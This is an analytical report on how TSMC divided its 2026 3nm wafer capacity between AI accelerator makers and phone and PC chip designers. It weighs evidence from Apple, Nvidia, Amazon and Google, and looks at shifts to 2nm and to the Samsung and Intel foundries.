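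The forecast for 2027 implies a severe cut for everyone else. According to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026), which relays a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News, capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 180,000 by the end of 2026. If it climbs steadily and then stays at 180,000 throughout 2027, the split looks roughly like this:

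| Million 3nm wafers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Everything else | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.83 | 2.16 |

AI would gain about 760,000 wafers, but total output would grow by only 330,000. The other 430,000 would have to come from phones, PCs and other products, about as many as the whole phone industry was due to use in 2026. New fabs should raise output further during 2027, so other customers would lose fewer wafers to AI.

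SemiAnalysis seems to have changed its outlook sharply between January and March, and it could do so again. In January, Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to pass Apple in 3nm wafers by the last quarter of 2027. In March, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast recalled a SemiAnalysis figure of around 70% for Nvidia's share of 3nm capacity by 2027, and Patel did not dispute it. If all non-AI customers together get only 14% that year, Apple must fall behind Nvidia well before the last quarter.

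SemiAnalysis kept the headline figures of roughly 60% and 86% in the posts on X collected in PulseAugur's *AI hardware bottleneck shifts to memory, consuming most advanced wafers*. One post goes further than the article and describes the supply of the best accelerators as "effectively a policy decision" inside two or three companies: TSMC, Apple and Samsung. Including Apple makes sense because Apple decides how many of its wafers to give up, but it also means that TSMC is not the only company deciding who gets capacity.

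Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projects that Nvidia will provide about 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026 and Apple about 18%, across all nodes, not just 3nm. It supports the view that accelerators are displacing phone chips as TSMC's most important business. But it also projects that Apple's spending will grow by 20% in the year, so a smaller share for Apple doesn't necessarily mean that TSMC is selling it less.

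### Turning phone wafers into accelerators

Chiam and colleagues work out what AI companies would gain if some of the 437,000 phone wafers expected in 2026 went to them instead. The extra chips would be either Nvidia's Rubin or Google's TPU v7. Dividing by the number of wafers gives the chips per wafer:

| Phone wafers moved | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s | Rubins per wafer | TPUs per wafer |
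|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (21,850) | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| 25% (109,250) | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million | 6.4 | 13.7 |

The two results for Rubin differ only because of rounding. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, the smaller transfer would produce 0.14 million GPUs, which rounds to 0.1 million. The larger transfer gives a more reliable ratio because rounding affects it less.

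Even 6.4 GPUs per wafer is surprisingly low. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres, and each Rubin uses two chips of about that size, so a wafer without defects would yield about 32 GPUs. Defects account for some of the difference. The rest is probably due to the other 3nm chips that each GPU needs, such as its share of a Vera processor and of the network switches.

Another of Patel's figures supports this reading. He said a gigawatt of Rubin data-centre capacity needs about 55,000 3nm wafers. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, that makes 352,000 GPUs, which leaves a plausible 2.8 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the processors, networking and cooling. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis, so this shows that its numbers are consistent but not that they are right.

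Making these GPUs would leave the phone industry with far fewer processors. The 109,250 wafers could otherwise make up to 70 million phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, or about 100 for each extra Rubin.

Moving the wafers might not produce the accelerators, because accelerators also need memory. Patel estimates that the same gigawatt requires about 170,000 wafers of DRAM (the working memory of computers), roughly three for every 3nm wafer. The larger transfer would require nearly 340,000 more DRAM wafers in a year when memory was already scarce.

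Much of that DRAM goes into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks that sit beside the processor in an accelerator's package. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Memory makers accepted this while HBM was more profitable, but by March ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that it earned them about as much or more. Chiam and colleagues concluded that accelerator companies would probably have to pay more than their contract prices to get extra HBM.

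Lower sales of phones and PCs would free some memory, but HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The production lines that make those bits could meet only about a quarter of that demand if they switched to HBM. SemiAnalysis expected a fall of just 10–15%, and thought memory makers had already planned for it.

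Packaging could also be an obstacle, because TSMC planned its CoWoS capacity around the 3nm wafers it expected to have for accelerators, and a sudden transfer of wafers from phones would exceed that plan. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its 3–5nm wafers, which suggests that wafers were not the main limit that year. The 12% includes 5nm wafers and leaves out host processors and network chips, so it doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's 60% figure for 2026. In April, Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) reported that the bank saw HBM and packaging substrates as the key constraints on AI chips.

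### Did TSMC choose, or did phone demand fall?

AI chips' share of 3nm capacity would have risen in 2026 even if TSMC had no preference for them, because some phone companies had long planned to move their best processors to 2nm. Chiam and colleagues accept that these plans explain part of the shift forecast for 2027, although they think the shortage sped it up.

Expensive memory was also hurting phone sales. Phone-chip customers had placed their 2026 orders expecting sales to grow by a few per cent, but by March there were signs that sales would fall by a little over 10%. If the industry planned for 3% growth and sales fell by 12% instead, it would need about 15% fewer chips. That would free about 64,000 wafers, enough for about 400,000 Rubins by SemiAnalysis's ratio, without TSMC turning down any orders. The number could be lower, since 3nm chips go mostly into expensive phones, whose buyers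 may care less about the price of memory.

The reallocation example itself describes this process. Chiam and colleagues call smartphones a possible "release valve" and expect wafers to become available as phone companies cut their orders. They also write that one company can get more wafers only if others give up wafers they already hold. TSMC would then decide who received the freed wafers, which is a much smaller power than taking them from a customer that still wanted them.

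Some evidence suggests that TSMC also pressed phone companies directly. Culpium reported that Wei visited Apple in August 2025 to announce the largest price rise in years, and that Apple now had to compete for capacity it once dominated. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said Apple was being squeezed out "a little bit". He thought TSMC might trim Apple's orders to what it judged Apple needed, but did not expect it to drop Apple from 2nm to make room for AI. Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% too much and cut back during the year, so trimmed orders would leave it with no spare chips if a phone sold unexpectedly well.

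Patel's account of how TSMC treated AI companies is harder to reconcile with a simple rule that AI comes first. He said that Google asked TSMC for more capacity late in 2025, after demand for its AI products jumped, and that TSMC replied it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Nvidia had signed non-cancellable orders much earlier, while Google and Amazon hesitated or had delays with their chips. Patel called this a narrative he had pieced together from supply-chain data, so the details are uncertain. If it is roughly right, the date of the order mattered a great deal even among AI companies, and a large late order for AI chips did not displace customers who had already booked.

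If TSMC had given AI chips strict priority, the effect on customers' supply would also have been clearer. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* estimates demand for advanced wafers at 110–120% of TSMC's capacity. Suppose the same was true of 3nm, and AI companies received everything they ordered, taking 60 of every 100 wafers TSMC could make. Other customers would then share the remaining 40 against orders for 50 to 60, and get 67–80% of what they wanted. Under equal treatment, every customer would get 83–91%. TSMC refused Nvidia and Broadcom some of the extra capacity they asked for, so AI chips had at most partial priority.

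In September, Chen's supply-chain sources said that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had gained 3nm capacity after sending more AI designs to TSMC for production. This looks like a preference for AI if a phone-chip designer was waiting for the same wafers and could have used them. But if phone companies had already cut their orders, TSMC may have sold the wafers to the customer that still wanted them.

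## Who got the wafers

The three accounts of how TSMC allocated its 3nm capacity imply different outcomes for particular customers, some of which have told investors whether they had enough chips.

### What each account predicts

| Customer | If long-standing customers came first | If TSMC had no favourites | If AI chips came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: long-standing, mostly consumer devices | Gets its whole order and first claim on spare wafers | Gets what it booked, with no special help if it needs more | Waits for spare wafers and may lose some it ordered |
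| Nvidia: long-standing, mostly AI | Gets its whole order and first claim on spare wafers | Gets what it booked | Gets its whole order and first claim on spare wafers |
| Amazon and Google: AI, with shorter histories as large chip customers | Wait behind Apple and Nvidia | Do as well as their booking dates allow | Get spare wafers before Apple does |
| Smaller or new designers | Old ones do better than new ones | Old and new ones do equally well if they booked together | AI start-ups do better than phone-chip designers |

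Comparing Apple with Amazon is a much better way to tell whether TSMC favored longtime customers or AI chips than looking at Nvidia, which is a longtime customer that sells AI chips. Apple should have received spare 3nm wafers before Amazon if long relationships mattered most, and after Amazon if AI did.

TSMC's own account is the hardest to refute. While the bookings are secret, outsiders can't rule out that a customer that got fewer wafers than it wanted had booked late. The best test of the account is what happened when customers wanted more than they had booked.

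### Apple's shortage of chips

Apple was already short of iPhones in October 2025, five months before DigiTimes published its March report. MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2025 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2025) reported the shortage and quoted chief executive Tim Cook calling demand for the iPhone 17 "off the chart". MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026) put growth in iPhone revenue at 23.3% for the December quarter, and Apple expected its total revenue to grow 13–16% in the next quarter.

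By spring, advanced chips were in short supply. Apple raised the shortage of advanced-node capacity, among other subjects, in April, according to VectorShift, which offers automated summaries of earnings calls. On 4 May, Liu predicted in an analysis for DigiTimes that Macs would stay scarce until TSMC made more 2nm chips.

The shortage got worse over the summer, even though Apple (2026) reported its best June quarter ever, with revenue up 16% to $109.4 billion. According to iClarified, Apple ran short mainly of Macs that quarter, and to a lesser extent of iPhones and iPads, and expected the shortage to grow significantly in the September quarter and affect all three. In *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*, Oreskovic (2026) also reported that Apple expected severe supply constraints to affect iPhone and Mac sales in the following months.

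In its autumn call on 2 November, Apple said that a lack of leading-edge capacity for its own chips had been the main supply constraint in the September quarter, but that the problem was easing as more products moved to 2nm (Chen, 2026, *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*). Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, described another record quarter with very strong iPhone and Mac sales.

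The shortage seems to have cost Apple less than its warnings suggested. Revenue grew 12% to $114.5 billion, above Apple's forecast of 9–11% (Michael Parekh, *Apple's Record Quarter as the Ternus Era Unfolds*, 2026). Growth had slowed by four percentage points since the June quarter, but Apple had expected exchange rates to take off about 2.5 points. If they did, the other 1.5 points amount to roughly $1.5 billion of revenue. The shortage may have cost more than that, because growth might have risen if Apple had had enough chips.

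### Whether Apple ordered too little

Cook told investors in July that the shortage was not a supplier's fault and, in VectorShift's summary, attributed it to Apple's forecasts. iPhone revenue had grown 22% and Mac revenue 29%, far above Apple's already high expectations, and the supply chain was less flexible than usual.

A company can run short of chips even if its foundry delivers everything it ordered. Suppose Apple sold 100 Macs last year, expected to sell 115 this year and ordered 115 processors. If buyers want 135, Apple is 20 short. In a normal year TSMC could probably have made some of the missing 20, but in 2026 other customers had already booked the capacity it would have used.

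The sales figures support Cook's explanation. The Mac was the product in shortest supply in the June quarter, but its revenue also grew faster than the iPhone's. That is much easier to explain if demand exceeded a generous order than if TSMC had sharply cut Apple's allocation. Shrivastava (2026), in *Apple postQ*, found that demand for iPhones and Macs also beat analysts' consensus forecast.

Cook also had reasons to explain the shortage this way, since Apple depends on TSMC and gains nothing by criticising it in public, and selling more than expected is a flattering reason to run short. *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease* (Liu, 2026) reported that supply-chain sources thought Apple was less confident about sales of its 2026 products than its presentation to investors suggested. Parekh wrote that sales in China fell more than $1 billion short of analysts' estimates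 and that iPad sales were weak. Apple may therefore have blamed supply for some sales it would have lost anyway, though the iPad was also among the products it expected to run short.

TSMC may instead have trimmed the margin of about 10% that Apple usually adds to its orders, as Patel thought it might. This would look the same from outside. In the example, Apple might have wanted 125 processors to be safe and TSMC might have agreed to 115. Apple would still be 20 short, but TSMC's decision would have caused half of the gap.

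Apple did not have first claim on wafers meant for TSMC's other customers. It reported the shortage in April. A wafer takes three to four months to make, so TSMC could have delivered extra chips by late summer if it had been willing to take 3nm capacity from other customers, but by then Apple's shortage was worse. TSMC may well have given Apple some extra wafers, but not enough to end the shortage.

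Apple's situation improved when it moved products to 2nm, where it had less competition from accelerators. Its relationship with TSMC may have helped it there, since Apple has bought most of the early output of TSMC's new nodes for a decade. But priority on a node Apple helped to launch doesn't show that it had priority on 3nm after the AI companies arrived.

### Nvidia and the meaning of "dominate"

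In September, Chen's supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging. This doesn't show that TSMC favoured them, because a large customer can dominate output while receiving a smaller share of its order than others do. For example, if Apple ordered 100 wafers and received 85, while a small designer ordered 10 and received 9, Apple would have received 85% of its order and the small designer 90%.

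The same problem applies to Nvidia, which grew enormously in 2026 even though TSMC refused some of its requests. Those refusals rule out strict priority for either long-standing or AI customers, but TSMC may still have mildly favored either group. To measure any such preference, we would need to compare the fraction of its order that Nvidia received with the fractions other customers received.

### Amazon's gain and Google's refusal

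The best evidence about Amazon is that its chip unit had gained extra 3nm capacity by September. TSMC evidently changed customers' shares from the previous year. Chen wrote that it was adjusting its allocation of advanced capacity because large customers had changed their orders and the supply of wafers and packaging was changing.

Amazon gained this capacity in the same quarter that Apple was short of advanced chips. If TSMC had put long-standing customers first, it should have offered the wafers to Apple, provided Apple could still use them. Among comparisons between two customers, this is the strongest evidence that AI mattered more to TSMC than loyalty.

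However, Amazon may simply have taken wafers that Apple no longer wanted. TSMC would have started most of the wafers for Apple's September-quarter chips between spring and early summer. Capacity that Amazon gained in September would produce chips around the turn of the year, when Apple expected to need less 3nm capacity because its products were moving to 2nm. Part of Amazon's increase was probably already planned, since most Trainium3 output was due in the second half of the year.

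According to Patel, TSMC offered Google only a little of the extra capacity it wanted late in 2025. Google is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, so this suggests TSMC did not put those chips first, unless it had already committed nearly all its capacity to other AI companies. Chen's headline also mentions shifts involving MediaTek and Google's TPU, but the direction of those shifts is not public.

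Google and Amazon are imperfect examples of newcomers because both work with other chip companies. Google orders through Broadcom, and Epoch AI notes that Amazon gets help with Trainium from companies such as Marvell and Alchip. TSMC may have considered these partners' records too.

### AMD, Qualcomm and smaller designers

There is much less public evidence about other customers. AMD and Broadcom both asked TSMC for more wafers, as did nearly every large customer, but their requests don't show how much of their orders TSMC filled.

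MediaTek would be an especially useful case because it has bought from TSMC for many years and designs both custom AI chips and phone processors. If MediaTek ordered both on the same node at the same time, and TSMC filled a larger share of the AI chip orders, loyalty could not explain the difference. Qualcomm would be a good comparison with Apple, since both are long-standing customers with large phone businesses, but Apple is far larger. If Apple did much better, the reason would more likely be its size or advance commitments than the length of its relationship with TSMC.

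There is hardly any evidence about start-ups. Wei said in October that everyone in AI was working with TSMC, according to Zhang's transcript. That includes companies with a finished design and no firm delivery date, so it doesn't show that new customers were getting their orders filled. The chip designers who complained to DigiTimes in March were anonymous. We don't know whether they were old or new, or whether they made AI or phone chips, so we can't use their complaints to decide between the three accounts.

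### Revenue by market

TSMC publishes each market's share of its revenue every quarter, and the table converts those percentages into dollars. TSMC gave the 2026 percentages on its earnings calls, and the late 2025 percentages follow from the growth rates it reported in April.

| Quarter | Total revenue, US$ billion | High-performance computing | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 33.7 | 18.6 (55%) | 10.7 (32%) |
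| First quarter of 2026 | 35.9 | 21.9 (61%) | 9.3 (26%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 40.2 | 26.5 (66%) | 8.8 (22%) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 46.7 | 31.8 (68%) | 9.8 (21%) |

Phone revenue dipped in the first half of the year and then partly recovered, while computing revenue grew by $13 billion. Some of the dip was seasonal, because phone companies buy most of their chips ahead of the autumn launches. The fall in phones' share of revenue therefore doesn't by itself show that computing pushed them out.

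TSMC's revenue in dollars grew 41.2% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Huang Wei-po, *台積電財報*, roughly "TSMC's results", 2026). Computing was 57% of revenue in the earlier quarter, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Combined revenue from all other markets therefore rose from about $14.2 billion to $14.9 billion, and computing provided about 95% of TSMC's growth.

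This is only moderate evidence against the idea that TSMC took large amounts of capacity away from phones in 2026. TSMC raised its prices during the year, so customers outside computing may have paid slightly more for fewer wafers. The categories are also broad. TSMC counts PC processors as computing, so wafers for Macs raise the figure that people read as a measure of AI. The computing total also includes advanced packaging, so it can grow without any extra wafers.

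### Revenue by node

Revenue by node shows how much 3nm TSMC sold, but not to whom. The third-quarter figures show how little the two sets of percentages reveal when combined. Suppose TSMC's revenue was $100, of which $33 came from 3nm and $68 from computing. Those add up to $101, so at least $1 must have come from 3nm computing chips. At most, all $33 did. Computing's share of 3nm could therefore be anything between 3% and 100%. (The true limits differ a little, because TSMC calculates node percentages from wafer revenue alone.)

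The real figure is far above 3%. In April, when a Bank of America analyst asked which applications were driving 3nm demand, Wei said it was still high-performance computing and AI. But narrowing the range further requires estimates of what each customer makes on 3nm, such as SemiAnalysis's figure of just under 60% for AI in 2026.

TSMC's 2nm sales rose from roughly $1 billion in the second quarter to $3.2 billion in the third, assuming wafers brought in about 85% of its total revenue, as they did in late 2025. Phone revenue across all nodes rose by only about $1 billion, so if phones accounted for at least half of the 2nm growth, phone revenue on older nodes must have fallen slightly. This fits Apple's account of moving products off 3nm, which would have freed wafers for AI companies without TSMC having to take them from any customer.

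Revenue also lags behind allocation, because TSMC records it when it ships wafers, months after deciding whose designs to start. On the April call, its finance chief said inventory had risen by six days' worth, partly because of strong demand for 3nm. So some of the wafers customers were competing for in March were still in the factory, and TSMC would record their revenue in the second quarter or later.

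### The largest customers' shares

TSMC's annual report gives the share of revenue from each customer that accounted for more than 10%, but it does not name these customers or break down their spending by node. The figures help track how much TSMC depends on its biggest customers, but they don't show how customers below that threshold fared.

In an outside estimate, Creative Strategies projected that Apple would spend 20% more at TSMC in 2026 and provide about 18% of its revenue. SemiAnalysis estimated that Apple spent $24 billion in 2025, so 20% growth would bring its spending to $28.8 billion. That would be about 16% of TSMC's 2026 revenue, which comes to about $176 billion when its forecast for the fourth quarter is added to the first three quarters. Apple's share can fall two points below the projection even if Apple buys as much as it had planned, because TSMC sold more to other companies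 than analysts had expected.

These shares also combine spending on cheap and expensive products. Nvidia's spending may include CoWoS packaging or 5nm wafers for Blackwell, and Apple's may include 2nm wafers. Ranking 3nm customers by total spending could easily put them in the wrong order.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI comes closest to counting wafers by chip designer. It estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold each quarter, then works back about ten weeks to when TSMC finished the wafers. It calculates how many wafers were needed from the size of the chips and the share of chips that worked, and compares the result with its revenue-based estimate of total supply.

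The estimates attribute 12% of 3–5nm wafers in 2025 to the four designers, or about 460,000 wafers. But they stop in December 2025, before most of the accelerators had moved to 3nm. Nvidia was then selling mainly Blackwell, which is not a 3nm chip, so even an exact count of its wafers would show very little about 3nm. The estimates also leave out phone chips.

Epoch AI's estimates are least certain for Google and Amazon, the customers that matter most here. Epoch AI can check its estimate of Nvidia's production against the $21.4 billion of inventory on Nvidia's balance sheet. It can't do the same for Google and Amazon because they have their chips made through partners, so it has to extrapolate their late-2025 production from earlier trends.

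Epoch AI estimates TSMC's 3nm wafer sales for 2025 by dividing 3nm revenue by a wafer price. For 2026, assuming $20,000 a wafer and that wafers again make up 85% of total revenue, the same method gives about 127,000 wafers a month in the first quarter, 171,000 in the second and 218,000 in the third. The first two figures agree well with press estimates of capacity. The method works less well for the third quarter, where its estimate is about a fifth above the 180,000 a month that Taiwan's Economic Daily News expected by the end of the year.

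TSMC may have produced more wafers than expected, but higher prices probably explain much of the difference. Assuming a 15% price increase lowers the third-quarter figure to 190,000. Epoch AI warns that using a fixed price will overstate the number of wafers if the real price is higher, and that customers may pay different prices depending on their volumes and contracts. So even a list of each customer's total spending on 3nm would not show exactly how many wafers it received.

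### How the predictions fared

| Customer | Long-standing customers first | No favourites | AI chips first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Wrong if the priority was strict; a milder one is possible | Fits, especially if Apple under-forecast | Partly right: Apple lacked extra wafers, but there is little sign that it lost many it had booked |
| Nvidia | Wrong if strict | Fits, but so would many outcomes | Wrong if strict |
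| Amazon and Google | Amazon's gain counts against it; Google's refusal fits | Fits if Google asked late and Amazon's increase was in the plan | Right for Amazon, mostly wrong for Google |
| Smaller or new designers | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The view that TSMC had no favourites fits the most cases, but that is only modest evidence for it, because few outcomes would contradict it. The best support comes from Apple and Google, which have different products and different histories with TSMC. Both reportedly wanted more capacity than they had booked, and neither got as much as it wanted.

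The idea that TSMC favors loyal customers is weakest for 3nm. Apple has done more than any other customer to pay for TSMC's new nodes, but it was still short of chips for at least two quarters. The wafers Amazon gained in September make the idea look even weaker, unless Apple no longer needed them.

It's still plausible that TSMC favored AI companies when it allocated capacity that nobody had booked or that phone companies had given up. Amazon's gain is a good example of what that would look like. It's much harder to find a case in which TSMC took booked 3nm wafers from a phone-chip designer that still wanted them and gave them to an AI company.

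## What companies short of 3nm capacity did

The chip designers who told DigiTimes in March that they were hesitating over orders were anonymous. No named company seems to have admitted since then that it turned customers away for lack of 3nm wafers. Few would want to, because their customers might then buy elsewhere. Apple and Nvidia, the two largest users of TSMC's advanced capacity, did tell investors that supply was limiting their sales. But there is much less evidence about small designers, who probably had the fewest alternatives.

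A small designer would hesitate to promise chips it might not get the wafers to make. Suppose it is sure of 600 wafers and has an even chance of getting 400 more. It earns $10,000 per wafer on chips it delivers, and loses $15,000 per wafer, in penalties and damaged business, on chips it promises but can't deliver. If it accepts an order that needs the extra 400 wafers, it will lose an average of $2,500 on each of them, so it should decline. It should accept only if its chance of getting the wafers is above 60%, as it would be in an ordinary year.

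By June, customers were waiting more than a year for 3nm chips, according to *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel* (Tsai, 2026). A wafer spends only three to four months in the factory, so customers spent most of the wait in a queue. A chip designer that ordered in June could not count on having chips before the summer of 2027. It could wait, move the chip to 2nm, keep selling an older chip, or go to Samsung or Intel.

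### Moving to 2nm

In January, TSMC was pointing customers towards 2nm, but only those still in the early stages of planning a product, according to TechNode. TSMC's 2nm process uses a new kind of transistor, the nanosheet, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon, whereas 3nm transistors are upright fins. Engineers therefore can't reuse a finished 3nm layout and have to draw the chip again under different design rules, so companies that moved earlier lost less work.

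In July, *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reported that phone-chip designers were all upgrading their flagship processors to 2nm during 2026, more to escape the crowded 3nm process than to improve specifications. In January, TechNode had named Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek among the main 2nm customers.

The shortage was probably only part of the reason, since some phone companies had long planned the move. A processor for a phone launched in autumn 2026 would have been in development by about 2024, long before DigiTimes reported on rationing. But by June 2024 customers had booked most 3nm capacity into 2026, so a careful planner could have foreseen a shortage. The shortage may have affected how many models moved, and how soon, more than whether the flagship did.

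2nm capacity soon became tight too. According to Liu's July headline, cloud AI was already squeezing it, and AMD was using 2nm for the computing tiles of its MI400 accelerator. In September, Liu (2026) wrote in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* that phone-chip companies had moved only selected flagships to 2nm and might have to keep splitting their products between nodes through 2027. That means paying for designs, masks and testing on two processes at once, while any chip left on 3nm still has to wait for 3nm capacity.

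TSMC expects its annual 2nm output to double in 2027, according to Yicai, but Chiam and colleagues expect AI chips to move to 2nm after 3nm, so phone companies may have to compete with them for capacity again. Apple is the only named company that has described real relief from moving to 2nm, and smaller phone-chip designers can't expect to get as much of a new node's early output as Apple does.

### Keeping older chips on sale

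Chiam and colleagues wrote that companies outside AI might have to keep selling their existing products for longer if they could not get enough 3nm wafers. This requires no new engineering. The masks already exist, and by then the foundry has usually fixed most of the faults in the process. But the company loses sales if a competitor brings out a better product.

They gave no example, and outsiders would struggle to find one, because a delay caused by a wafer shortage looks the same from outside as one caused by a design fault. Nvidia sold more of its older Blackwell accelerators than Rubins in 2026, but Chiam and colleagues attributed this to Blackwell's more mature supply chain. Those sales are therefore weak evidence that the wafer shortage led Nvidia to keep selling an older product for longer.

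Customers had booked all of TSMC's 5nm and 4nm capacity in the second quarter, as well as its 3nm, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited by Moon (2026) in *Why TSMC's capacity crunch opens the door for Samsung's foundry*. TSMC was also converting 5nm machines to make 3nm chips. A company that already had 5nm wafers could carry on, but one that tried to switch from 3nm to 5nm would have to wait for capacity there too.

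Shaik (2026) reported in August, in *Samsung Foundry's 4nm production fully booked through next year*, that Samsung also had no 4nm capacity left for 2027 and was offering customers 5nm instead. A 5nm chip might be good enough for a car or a cheap phone, but hardly for a product meant to compete with 3nm chips.

### Why changing foundry is slow

On TSMC's July call, Wei made his remark about buying milk at 7-Eleven after Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about American companies that were talking to Samsung and Intel. Wei said a customer has to understand a foundry's technology and try it with test chips, and then the two companies have to prepare the capacity and increase output. By his estimate, the whole process takes about five years.

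Much of the work is in the design. Engineers have to lay out the chip again and get new versions of the ready-made blocks they license from other companies, such as the circuits that connect a processor to memory, because those blocks are also designed for a particular process. The chip designer's customers may also want to test the redesigned chip before they put it in a product.

Kundojjala and colleagues estimated that this would cost Apple $2–5 billion. A smaller company would spend less but has fewer chips to spread the cost over. A $300 million redesign would add $3 to the cost of each chip for a company that sells 100 million chips, and $100 for one that sells 3 million.

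Wei's estimate of five years to switch foundries is probably too long for some customers. On TSMC's April call, he said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, or three to five years in total. Adding capacity therefore seems to account for much of his estimate, and a customer can skip most of that wait if the rival foundry has idle machines. A large customer that needs a new fab might well wait five years, but a small one could perhaps move in two or three. Wei also had an obvious interest in making the switch sound difficult.

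Redesigning a chip for another foundry would have taken too long to help in 2026, even if it took only two years. A company that started when the DigiTimes report appeared would have had chips to sell in spring 2028, when TSMC's first additional 3nm fab should already be running. Only companies that had started before most people noticed the shortage could get chips from another foundry while it lasted.

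### Samsung

Several companies did approach TSMC's competitors, but their dealings ranged from signed contracts to rumours. By early December they stood roughly as follows:

| | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, or announced by one of the companies | Tesla, Faraday, OpenAI | An unnamed customer, Socionext, Microsoft (packaging) |
| Reported by others as existing business | Nvidia | Amazon and Google (packaging) |
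| Reported as possible orders or talks | AMD, Amazon, BYD, Google | Apple |

Tesla has gone furthest. According to Chiam and colleagues, Samsung has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC is also due to make. Tesla therefore has to pay for two versions of each design, and in return it gets access to capacity at both companies. This did not ease its shortage in 2026, because volume production of AI5 is not due until mid-2027.

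The headline of TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) names Nvidia, Tesla and Qualcomm as new Samsung clients. But the article's summary, based on a Nikkei Asia report, lists Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD as companies that had either placed orders or were negotiating. Because the list doesn't separate orders from negotiations, it can't show how much work left TSMC.

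Chiam and colleagues reported in March that Samsung had entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, but gave the details only to subscribers to their foundry model. Wccftech named Apple among the clients driving interest in Samsung's foundry but didn't name a product, and it called AMD only a potential client.

Google's position seems to have changed little since June. On 2 December, Lee (2026) wrote in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* that Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer. If so, Google was probably one of the companies negotiating in June, unless the two reports concern different chips.

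Two newer customers have gone beyond talks. OpenAI says it is researching and producing next-generation chips with Samsung (Hsiao, 2026, *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*). In October, Samsung won a 2nm order from Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others (Lillian Chen, 2026, *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint*). The order extends Samsung's 2nm business from phones to cloud AI, though its size will depend on how much Faraday's client can sell.

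### How much Samsung could take on

Samsung's factories were filling up. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle*, expected them to approach full use in the second half of 2026, and Shaik put their earlier level at around 70–80%. According to Moon, Samsung had raised prices by up to 15% on some new orders for 4nm, 5nm and 8nm chips. Its foundry business had lost money for years and probably could not have raised prices if customers had had a cheaper alternative.

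But not all of this work had come from TSMC. Some of it was base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of AI memory stacks, and Samsung is one of the largest makers of that memory. Samsung's share of the foundry market fell to 5.9% in the second quarter, while TSMC's rose to 72.5%.

Samsung could have absorbed little of the shortage. Given those shares and TSMC's revenue of $40.2 billion that quarter, Samsung's foundry business must have brought in about $3.3 billion. If wafers made up 85% of TSMC's revenue, it sold roughly $11.3 billion of 3nm and 2nm wafers. Analysts assumed that demand for those nodes was 30–50% above supply, which would make the unmet demand worth $3.4–5.6 billion a quarter. That is at least as much as Samsung's foundry sold across all its nodes.

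Most of the capacity that was filling up was also no substitute for TSMC's 3nm. A company that needed one would probably want Samsung's 2nm, where yields were still a problem. Suppose a wafer holds 600 phone processors. If TSMC charges $20,000 for it and 80% of them work, each good chip costs about $42. If Samsung charges $15,000 but only 35% work, roughly the yield that Kundojjala and colleagues estimated for its 3nm process, each good chip costs about $71. A designer that sells its chip for $200 could accept that cost if it would otherwise have no chips, but one that sells it for $60 would lose money on each. Makers of cheap chips were among the companies most at risk from the shortage.

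Samsung has more capacity coming at its plant in Taylor, Texas. Tsai's industry sources said Samsung's plan to turn its foundry business around by 2028 depended on running that plant smoothly and winning large orders. But TSMC will also be opening new 3nm fabs by then. Rißka, in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*, blamed Samsung and Intel for being unable to fill the gap, because Samsung had missed its chance to expand and Intel had postponed its own expansion.

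### Intel

Until recently, Intel used 18A, its most advanced process, only for its own products. On 18 November its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced that Intel had signed the first outside customer. That customer will use 18A-P, an improved version, according to *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026). In June 18A-P entered risk production, in which a chipmaker runs small batches to prove that a process works.

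Intel has not named the customer or disclosed the size of the order, so the number of wafers TSMC has lost, if any, is unknown. The deal may not be Intel's first of this kind, because the Japanese chip designer Socionext said in August that it would develop new chips on 18A-P. Stan noted that Intel had not explained how the new customer differed from Socionext.

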